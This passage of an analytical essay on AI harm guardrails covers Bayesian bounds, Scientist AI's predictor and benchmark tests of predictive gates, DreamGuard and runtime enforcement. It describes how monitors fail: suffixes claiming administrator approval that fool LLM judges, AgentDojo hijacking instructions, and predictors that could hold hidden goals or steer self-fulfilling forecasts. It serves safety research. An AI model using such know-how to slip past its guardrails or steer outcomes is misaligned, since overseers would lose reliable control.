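The posterior may not even settle on the closest theory. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which half the points scattered around a flat line and the other half lay exactly on it. All the theories assumed the same noise everywhere. The flat line was the best theory available and had substantial prior probability, but as the data grew, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves that predicted badly. Grünwald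 and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether this happens with real data.

### What remains of the pessimist's guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove a bound of 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w) for their pessimistic agent, where w is the true theory's prior. This bound gives no assurance as w approaches zero.

A variant of the argument, which is not in their paper, doesn't need the true theory to be on the list. Suppose every theory on the list has a copy that predicts zero reward forever after an unprecedented event E, and each copy has c times its original's prior. Until E happens, each copy's posterior stays c times its original's, so the copies together hold c/(1 + c) of the posterior, whatever the data are. If 1 − β is smaller than this, the theories the agent consults must include at least one copy. As in the original proof, the agent then avoids causing E or asks the mentor. If c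 = 0.001, β = 0.9991 is high enough.

In the example, this agent would refuse the first hot batch even with odds of 128,000 to 1 in favour of A, because a copy of A predicts that the batch will end all reward. It would also refuse if hot batches were harmless.

The list still has to be rich enough for its copies to detect E, but this is easier than predicting everything correctly. The performance guarantee does need the true theory, because its proof relies on the leading theories' predictions approaching the truth. Without the true theory, the agent may remain worse than its mentor or keep asking for help indefinitely.

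### Does checking the list amount to checking safety?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that people can't rely on the guardrail's guarantee until they establish that the system's picture of the world is adequate. The forum automatically rejected the post, so it carries little authority, but the objection is serious.

The objection that the true theory may be missing from the list is weakest where people understand the possible failures well. People can know that a list contains the true theory without knowing which one it is. Engineers might be confident that a type of vessel fails in one of five ways, and check that the list covers all five, without knowing whether this vessel is cracked. The guardrail then applies this general knowledge to a decision about one batch. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for an agent that can write software, send messages and spend money.

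Another answer is to put every computable theory on the list. Cohen and Hutter say that a class this large would make the assumption that the true theory is on the list "innocuous". People would no longer have to check the list, but the true theory's prior could be extremely small. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller. The plausible set would then include a vast number of disastrous theories that the data haven't refuted, and the agent might never act. Nobody could compute the posteriors either.

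The post also claims that the bound has "no approximately-correct fallback", which is too strong for short runs. Let d be the divergence of a theory from the truth per observation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two over n observations. Combined with the bound on the posterior, it gives

P(posterior falls below δ × prior within n observations) ≤ δ + √(n × d/2).

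For theory B with δ = 0.05, this is 0.16 after 100 observations and 0.39 after 1,000, and reaches 1 after about 7,700. A theory that is nearly right about ordinary outcomes and right about harm can therefore protect the agent for a while. The objection is strongest for an agent with a limited list of theories and a lot of data. In that case, people need a reason, independent of the agent's posterior, to think a theory that doesn't understate harm will stay in the set.

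### Theories that cover only part of the world

The bounds based on partial explanations that Bengio and colleagues hope for would also be easier to compute, because complete theories are very large.

In the example, the agent could keep separate credences about quality and about ruptures. The quality tests would then leave its credence in a rupture probability of 0.60 at the prior value of 0.5, and the guardrail would block the hot batch. This protection depends on dividing the problem correctly. If worn seals lower quality before they cause a rupture, an agent that treats the two questions separately will miss the warning. False alarms would also last longer, because ordinary data would no longer refute them.

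Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, gives partial theories a mathematical form. Each theory is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a theory might give a hot batch at least a 0.5 chance of rupturing the vessel and leave the quality of ordinary batches open. The agent has a prior over such theories and evaluates each plan by its worst case within each theory. The true distribution has to belong to one of the sets, but it no longer has to be listed individually.

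The drawback is that the agent assumes the worst about anything a theory leaves open. If a theory places no limit on the chance of a rupture in a hot batch, the agent evaluates the batch under that theory as if a rupture were certain. It will run the batch only if theories that place a low limit on that chance have enough weight to offset this.

### Slower updating

Another response is to give the data less influence. A learning rate η between 0 and 1 changes Bayes' rule to

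new credence ∝ prior × (probability of the data under the theory)^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. In the example, A's advantage after 50,000 batches is about 3.2 to 1 with η = 0.1, instead of 128,000 to 1 under the ordinary rule. The posterior average probability of a rupture is then 0.14, so a harm cap of 0.01 blocks the hot batch. But a fixed rate only postpones the error, because the posterior average still falls below the cap after about 173,000 batches, compared with about 17,000 under the ordinary rule.

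Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses the rate from the data. On 100 points from their simulation, it set the rate to about 0.4 and predicted well, while ordinary updating did badly. It sets the rate far below 1 only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. Here the posterior concentrates on A, which predicts ordinary batches perfectly, so SafeBayes would be unlikely to lower the rate much. Other methods that Jewson reviews set the rate so that the posterior's intervals contain the right value as often as they should. These methods also improve only estimates of what can be learned from the data, which contain no information about hot batches.

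Slower updating also makes the agent slower to dismiss false alarms. Suppose a sound vessel shows an anomaly in 10 percent of scans and a cracked one in 30 percent, and the agent starts with equal credence in each possibility. If the vessel is sound and anomalies appear at the expected rate, the credence in a crack falls below 0.0005 after about 65 scans under the ordinary rule, and after about 650 with η = 0.1. A guardrail with α = 0.0005 would block hot batches until the credence fell that low.

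### Sets of priors

An agent that doesn't trust any single prior can use a set of them. Under the maxmin expected utility rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), it chooses the action with the best worst-case average:

maximise over actions: min over priors P in the set of E_P[U(action)].

Using a set of priors doesn't replace a missing theory. Suppose the set contains every prior that gives B between 0.01 and 0.99, and that a hot batch gains 1 if the vessel holds and loses 100 if it ruptures. After 50,000 ordinary batches, even the prior most favourable to B gives B a posterior of only 0.0008. The worst-case value of the hot batch is 0.95, so the agent runs it. Dominitz and Manski (2026) make the general point in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that sets of priors are still sets of distributions over a fixed list of possibilities.

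The set protects the agent if the set covers what the data can't determine. If the chance of a rupture in a hot batch could be anything from 0 to 0.60, the worst-case value is −59.6, and no number of ordinary batches will change it. The agent will run a hot batch only if the highest probability in the set is below 1/101, or about 0.0099. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* that widening the range of worst cases can't raise the utility a decision guarantees.

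The agent's caution also depends on whether it takes the worst case before or after seeing the data. In an example from *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026), an official must approve or reject a policy after a study of another population. The effect in that population is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and the effect in the official's own population may differ from it by up to 1. Every prior in the set gives the policy an average effect of zero, so an official who takes the worst case before seeing the data values approval at zero, the same as rejection.

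Now suppose the study shows the right sign with probability 0.9. An official who takes the worst case after seeing the result assumes large effects if the news is bad and small ones if it is good. Averaged over both results, approving regardless of the study now appears to lose 0.8. No prior in the set gives that expected loss, because the calculation uses one prior for bad news and another for good news. Lim recommends this approach only for sets of priors whose structure prevents this mismatch. An agent that recalculates the worst case before each action works this way, so it may be more cautious than any of its priors justifies.

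### Allowing for outcomes nobody has listed

Dominitz and Manski add a residual state to the list, meaning "none of the above". They give it a degree of membership, m, between 0 and 1. Memberships express how seriously to take each state as a possibility and, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1. Since nobody can say exactly what happens in the residual state, people specify only a range for how much worse the risky action would be than the safe one.

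With the posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 from the original reactor example as memberships, running the hot batch is better than keeping the present temperature by 0.12 on average. Suppose an unforeseen problem would make it worse by between 1 and 100. The agent should then run the batch if m is at most 0.0012, and keep the present temperature if m is at least 0.12. Between those values, the rule doesn't rank the two options. Minimizing the largest weighted regret does rank them, and favours the present temperature once m is above about 0.008.

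This makes precise an argument that Dominitz and Manski quote from Grant and Quiggin (2013). If one option is well understood, the other depends on unknown unknowns, and most surprises are unpleasant, then an analysis of known risks alone will underestimate the harm from the second option. The argument assumes that surprises mostly affect that option. If the vessel could also fail unexpectedly at the present temperature, the case for staying there is weaker.

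How much the agent loses by not acting depends on m, which people have to choose by judgment. With m = 0.12, the agent gives up a hot batch whose known risks are acceptable, and ordinary batches provide no obvious reason to lower m. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision-makers find such numbers useful.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A missing theory is one way in which an argument for safety can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A now stands for "the argument is sound",

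P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a proof gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, but there is a 0.001 chance that the proof is flawed, in which case the risk is 0.01. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁵, 10,000 times the proven figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Proving a lower risk would therefore make little difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the total risk by only 0.01 percent.

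A 0.001 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply dose errors in 1 to 2 percent of cases. Flaws can occur in the underlying theory, the model or the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

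Safety reports for particle colliders have had flaws too. One analysis used about 30 steps to argue that the risk of an earlier collider producing a particle able to destroy the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 0.01 percent chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error. Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and Bostrom found that this kind of argument had overlooked a selection effect. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹² per year.

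One objection is that a flaw in the argument for a risk estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when the claimed risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since no argument is certain. They reply that not dropping a pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, so in cases like this the two risks cancel out.

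Guarding against flawed arguments leads to the most inaction when the stakes are extreme. If people accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety argument had a 0.0001 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues saw no basis for such a low figure and concluded that the safety report alone didn't justify going ahead. A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a 0.001 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 10⁻⁶, but only if they don't share an assumption such as realizability.

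The same formula shows that there is a limit to how much a stricter guardrail can reduce the risk. The guardrail for 25 hot batches had a lifetime bound of 0.10. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that its list contains no adequate theory, and that the risk of a rupture in that case is 0.60. The total is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.125. Tightening α and the harm cap until the bound is one in a million lowers the total only to about 0.03. Reducing it further requires a better list or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the list.

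## Harm predictors that are learned and approximate

Even with an adequate list of theories, nobody can compute exact posteriors for an agent that writes software or runs a plant, so a practical guardrail has to use a trained neural network to estimate the probability of harm. The network's estimate may differ from the exact posterior, which may itself differ from the truth.

### How an error margin tightens the cap

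Suppose the network's estimate never differs from the posterior average by more than e. The guardrail can keep the posterior average at or below the harm cap C by allowing an action only if

estimate ≤ C − e.

If the cap on the probability of harm is C = 0.01 and the network's estimate may be off by up to e = 0.004, the tightened cap is 0.006. Only actions whose posterior average probability of harm is at most 0.002 are then sure to pass, because the estimate for a riskier action might exceed 0.006. If e is 0.01 or more, no positive estimate is low enough to pass. When harm is rare, it helps to state the margin as a ratio. If the network may understate the odds of harm by up to a factor of 3, a cap of 0.01 tightens to about 0.0034.

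In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a margin of this kind for a network they propose to train. They assume that with enough computation, the network's error becomes small on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives in use. Even a tiny share can matter when an agent searches for rewarding actions, because the search can favour those whose risk the network understates, as it did with the high-yield reactor recipes. Tests on ordinary actions may not reveal such errors, because a capable agent can propose actions unlike any in the training data.

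An attacker can also exploit a guardrail's errors by changing the text it reads. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) calculates the margin this requires. If the agent takes T steps and people accept a probability δ of an unsafe run, the guardrail's probability of missing a violation must be at most δ/T at each step. If an attacker can raise that probability by up to η, the limit falls to δ/T − η. For δ = 0.05, T = 10 and η = 0.002, it falls from 0.005 to 0.003. With the same δ and T, this method can't provide a guarantee if η is 0.005 or more.

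Attackers can probably make a learned harm predictor miss many more harmful goals. Ray tested 11 language models as judges on descriptions of 35 harmful goals, with and without a 16-token suffix claiming an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, the suffix raised the share of harmful goals missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the models. The test used one suffix and one threshold, so a better attack might cause more misses, though a stricter threshold might reduce them.

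### Separating claims from facts

A network could also understate harm because it has acquired a goal of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes how training might cause this. Developers first train today's leading systems to imitate human text, then reward them for answers that people approve of, and either step could produce unintended goals. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, estimates the probabilities of statements and has no preference about what happens as a result.

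The predictor's training data separate claims from facts. Measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computations count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded only as something a particular source said on a particular date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data record as fact only that the page made this claim in 2025. The predictor has to estimate separately the probability that the claim is true.

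Suppose an inspector reports that a reactor vessel's wall is sound. He would report this with probability 0.99 if the wall is sound and 0.5 if it is cracked, because he often skips the scan. If the probability of a crack was 0.10 before the report, Bayes' rule lowers it to about 0.05. A system that treated the report as fact would lower it to zero.

During training, a second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record. When the record is a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data. People can then ask the guardrail whether a vessel will rupture, instead of whether someone will report a rupture. The earlier argument about tampering with the record of harm requires a system that can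 make this distinction.

Outside science, most of the data are claims, so the predictor may not learn to distinguish "X" from "someone said X". Bengio and colleagues argue that it would, because one fact can explain many claims by different people, so a model that includes the fact is more compact. The argument is weakest where most sources share a mistake and no measurement contradicts them. Tests could compare the predictor's answers to "X" and "someone said X", or to paraphrases and translations of the same statement. The paper sets requirements for converting raw text into labelled records but doesn't provide an algorithm, and it reports no experiments with a trained predictor.

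### Training that ignores what predictions cause

A forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. For example, publishing a forecast that a supplier will fail may drive away its customers and cause the failure. A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore learn to influence events so that they become easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training on a fixed dataset. No part of training, including the objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions, may favour a predictor because of the actual or expected effects of releasing its answers. The predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, such as what would happen to the supplier if the forecast were published. It treats publication as an outside intervention, and its answer must match the posterior given the fixed data. Developers can add outcomes observed after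 release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. If they kept whichever predictors had led to results they liked, they would again be selecting predictors for their effects.

The paper also gives a formal version, *consequence invariance*. If people relabel future outcomes in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, the exact posterior gives the relabelled questions the same answers as before. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and it moves up with the probability that the predictor announces, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor that wanted the number to reach 10 could announce 3/4 below 10 and 1/4 above it. Invariance forbids this, because swapping up and down requires that

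forecast of "up" at z = 1 − forecast of "up" at −z.

A forecast of 3/4 at 5 therefore requires a forecast of 1/4 at −5. But a predictor that steers the number towards 0 still satisfies this condition, so invariance doesn't exclude every hidden goal. A partly trained predictor may violate the condition through ordinary errors, so the paper requires the training process to be invariant but doesn't require this of every predictor it produces.

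### A limit on the rise in log-odds

The predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, surrounding software asks it for the probability of the harm event H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then calculates

rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a negative rise counts as zero. The software withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold, the *log-odds limit*. The same rule can apply to an agent's actions, with a safe default in place of withholding.

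The table shows the decisions for a limit of 1, including two for the hot batch, whose posterior average probability of a rupture was 0.0087.

| Probability of harm under the default | Probability if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 2.30 | Block |
| 0.001 | 0.0087 | 2.17 | Block |
| 0.004 | 0.0087 | 0.78 | Allow |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | Allow |

A harm cap of 0.01 would allow the first three and block the last. A limit of 1 means that a release must multiply the odds of harm by less than e, or about 2.7, whatever the starting odds. This limit applies only to the risk the system adds, and it is sensitive to small additions to the risk of a rare catastrophe. But the rise from 0.20 to 0.25 adds more than 5,000 times as much probability of harm as the rise from 0.000001 to 0.00001. From 0.20, the limit would allow a rise to about 0.40. People who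 care about the expected number of harms would also need to limit the absolute increase.

The rule assumes that withholding is safe. It also permits many small increases in the log-odds, which can add up to a large one. If ten releases each add 0.9 to the log-odds, together they multiply the odds by about 8,100, which raises a probability of 0.000001 to 0.008. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for the whole deployment and say that people would have to divide it among the releases.

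Estimation errors tighten this limit too. If each log-odds estimate may be off by 0.3, the difference between two of them may be off by 0.6, so a limit of 1 becomes 0.4. This accuracy is hard to achieve for rare harms, because even an error of 0.00001 in a probability, negligible for most purposes, is larger than the entire rise in the first row of the table. The paper assumes that errors in the probabilities become small, but errors in the log-odds of very rare events may still be large.

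The paper also raises any probability below some small floor to that floor, to avoid infinite log-odds. With a floor of 0.0001, both probabilities in the first row would become 0.0001 and the rise would be zero. A guardrail for one-in-a-million harms therefore needs a floor below one in a million and a network that is accurate for probabilities that small.

### The main bound and its two factors

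Training involves chance because the network starts with random weights and sees the data in random order. The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than the system-wide threshold, compared with a system that always abstains. Both probabilities of H are calculated from the exact posterior.

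The proof sorts predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same value of the training objective, and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have only their random starting weights.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

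P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within any band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times the initial share, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands, weighted by how often training ends up in each, gives the same bound.

If R_shell is 10⁻⁹, the bound is one in a million when training can increase the share a thousandfold, but it rises to 1 and gives no assurance when training can increase the share a billionfold. The proof requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. The safety case therefore depends on arguments that the product of R_shell and C_bad is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

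They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. If harming each user takes 100 messages that the guardrail wrongly passes, the predictor must make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1 percent of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

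The paper calls this figure illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and one flaw could cause all 10,000 of them. For example, if one predictor in a million underestimates the danger of every flattering message, R_shell could be as high as one in a million, however many messages the harm requires. The paper argues that widespread errors usually raise the training loss, and it requires training to include questions about harm. A predictor with this flaw would then be in a higher band, which training should move out of. This helps a bound calculated separately for each band, but it doesn't lower R_shell, which is the maximum over all bands.

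### How rarity could outweigh the effects of training

Appendix B of the paper calculates the bound separately for each band:

P(dangerous, given the band) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is the number of independent ways predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that could lead to the harm. K₀ allows for starting weights that favour dangerous predictors, and K allows for features of training that happen to favour them.

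In the simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, and only m of those dimensions matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of the squared error lies in them. The predictor is dangerous if the share is at least v, and the probability of this is at most

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), where b = m/d and v > b.

Suppose d = 10,000 and m = 100, so the average share is 1 percent. The bound is about 10⁻⁹⁰ if the harm requires a share of 5 percent, and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ if it requires 2 percent.

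The other terms can cancel much of this. According to the paper, K and ln N should each be of the order of m, which is 100 here. If K alone is 100, the bound for a 5 percent share rises from 10⁻⁹⁰ to about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the bound for a 2 percent share exceeds 1. If both are 100, the bound for a 5 percent share rises to 0.0016. Rarity therefore protects people only if d is much larger than m and harm requires a share well above the average. The geometry could also be less favourable, because predictors might be able to vary a lot in the directions that matter for harm without affecting the loss.

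K can be above zero even when training ignores consequences. Such training doesn't directly reward predictors for being dangerous, but dangerous predictors might share features that it favours, such as small gradients. Researchers could test this by checking whether such features identify the dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. They could also search low-loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The share of accurate predictors that are dangerous is hard to estimate by sampling, because random starting weights almost never produce an accurate predictor.

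Appendix A gives a simpler result that does not depend on the claim about C_bad. As computation increases, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole deployment, the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not guarantee safety after any particular amount of training. The main argument also requires the guardrail using the exact posterior to be safe, because otherwise the most accurate predictors would be dangerous.

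### Harms the argument doesn't cover

The definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior, not the true risk. Suppose the wall is cracked and the true risk of a rupture from the hot batch is 0.60, but the posterior average probability is 0.0087 for the hot batch and 0.004 at the present temperature. A predictor that reproduces the posterior exactly would allow the batch under a log-odds limit of 1, and the theorem wouldn't count this as a failure.

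In this respect, the argument is weaker than the 2024 bound, which used the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. People could partly make up for this by asking the predictor for the probability of a rupture given that the wall is cracked, but they would have to think of the crack themselves or rely on the Explainer to propose it. The paper also assumes realizability and that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to produce a harmful posterior.

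The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people who misuse an honest predictor. It also doesn't show that agents built on top of the predictor are safe, or that several predictors are safe when they interact. It only partly addresses hidden knowledge, because a network might represent something internally that the Explainer never puts into words.

LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. In the same statement, it says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" and calls the predictor the ideal solution for monitoring advanced AI systems. The claim about accuracy and safety concerns how training shapes the predictor, and a guardrail that withholds answers can still make a system less useful. The claim about monitoring needs to be tested in experiments.

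### Do predictions make language-model agents safer?

Unlike Scientist AI, most existing predictive guardrails use an ordinary language model to predict what a proposed action would lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four agents in three settings. In the first, the agent received no predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked eligible actions, and the agent had to revise any that the gate blocked.

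The agents worked on office-style tasks in HarnessAudit and on simulated household tasks in IS-Bench. Each cell gives the results without predictions, with optional advice, and with the gate. The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of household runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Agent | Office safety | Office completion | Household safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
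| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The gate improved every agent's safety score on the office tasks, but on the household tasks it clearly helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash. GPT-5.6-Terra's household score fell from 27.5 to 26.0 percent with the gate, but it rose from 29.4 to 31.6 percent if one excludes runs whose safety the evaluators couldn't determine. Agents used 6.3 times as many tokens with the gate as without prediction on the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

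Optional advice had little effect. The agents asked for it in 25 to 47 percent of office runs and in at most 16 percent of household runs. On the office tasks, they changed their next action after 88 to 95 percent of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0 to 20 percent. In one case, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its draft without checking further.

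Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions against recorded runs, up to six actions ahead. Several models detected far fewer of the risky actions after the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Accuracy can be misleading when risky actions are rare. If 5 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only one of them, with no false alarms, it is 96 percent accurate but misses 80 percent of the risky actions.

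The researchers tested whether agents use the content of the predictions by altering the gate's feedback to Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't require faithful use of the predictions. However, this version kept the original verdict on whether each action was risky, so the gate could still work without the explanation. Reversing the verdicts produced a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so its safety score is hard to interpret on its own.

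The most informative variation replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for ordinary predictions, so better forecasts of the next step wouldn't have helped much here. An action can pass every check on its immediate results and still lead to a later violation.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a guardrail designed to detect such sequences, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. The guardrail uses a small recurrent network, which updates a compact summary of the run after each action. One output estimates whether the proposed action is immediately hazardous, and another estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazard. The second output is trained to rise as the first hazardous step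 approaches.

DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per call on average and intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of the unsafe long runs. In a live test, it had a safety rate of 72.9 percent and kept 90.4 percent of task utility, which Lin and colleagues describe as the best trade-off among the guardrails they compared. These are the developers' own figures, and the safety rate is still far below what preventing irreversible harm would require. The developers set the intervention thresholds using safe runs, which can control the rate of false alarms but doesn't limit the rate of missed hazards.

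### Which policies a run-time guard can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any guardrail that can only check actions before they happen. Ray first assumes that the guardrail has a correct answer to every factual question about an action, and that it must never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Under these assumptions, the guardrail can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some action and the guardrail has enough memory to recognize that action.

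A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, as does a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't. Once the agent has paid, the guardrail can't undo the payment or force a confirmation, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was going to confirm it. A guardrail able to hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but not if the payment has to take effect before the confirmation.

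People may also want to check whether a set of rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can decide this in general if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can decide it for a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes spending limits and withdrawn permissions.

Many important rules depend on a judgment that can be wrong, such as whether an email contains private information. For a given amount of information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. Combining several judges that see the same information can't improve on this limit. Doing so requires more information about the action or its context.

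Conformal calibration can then limit the rate of misses, but it may have to block everything to do so. Ray found that all 23 judges in one test had to block everything to meet a target miss rate of 5 percent. The sample size alone explains this, because splitting the 35 violations in half left at most 18 for calibration, and the conformal formula requires at least 19 for that target, even with a perfect judge. With a target of 10 percent, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless requests.

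Tests on recorded actions also can't show how an agent will respond to being blocked. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a guardrail, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Recorded runs and the judge's scores aren't enough to distinguish the two, so testers have to run the agent with the guardrail in place.

Ray did this with a small language-model agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark with hidden instructions designed to hijack the agent. Each condition had 949 runs.

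| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The stricter guardrail prevented most attacks, but blocking 78 percent of calls at random would reduce 45 attacks to about 10 if each attack needed one call and the agent didn't try again. The guardrail probably didn't block calls at random, since the agent still completed 18 percent of its tasks. The improvement with the larger judge could be due to chance.

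In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, the stricter guardrail stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22.
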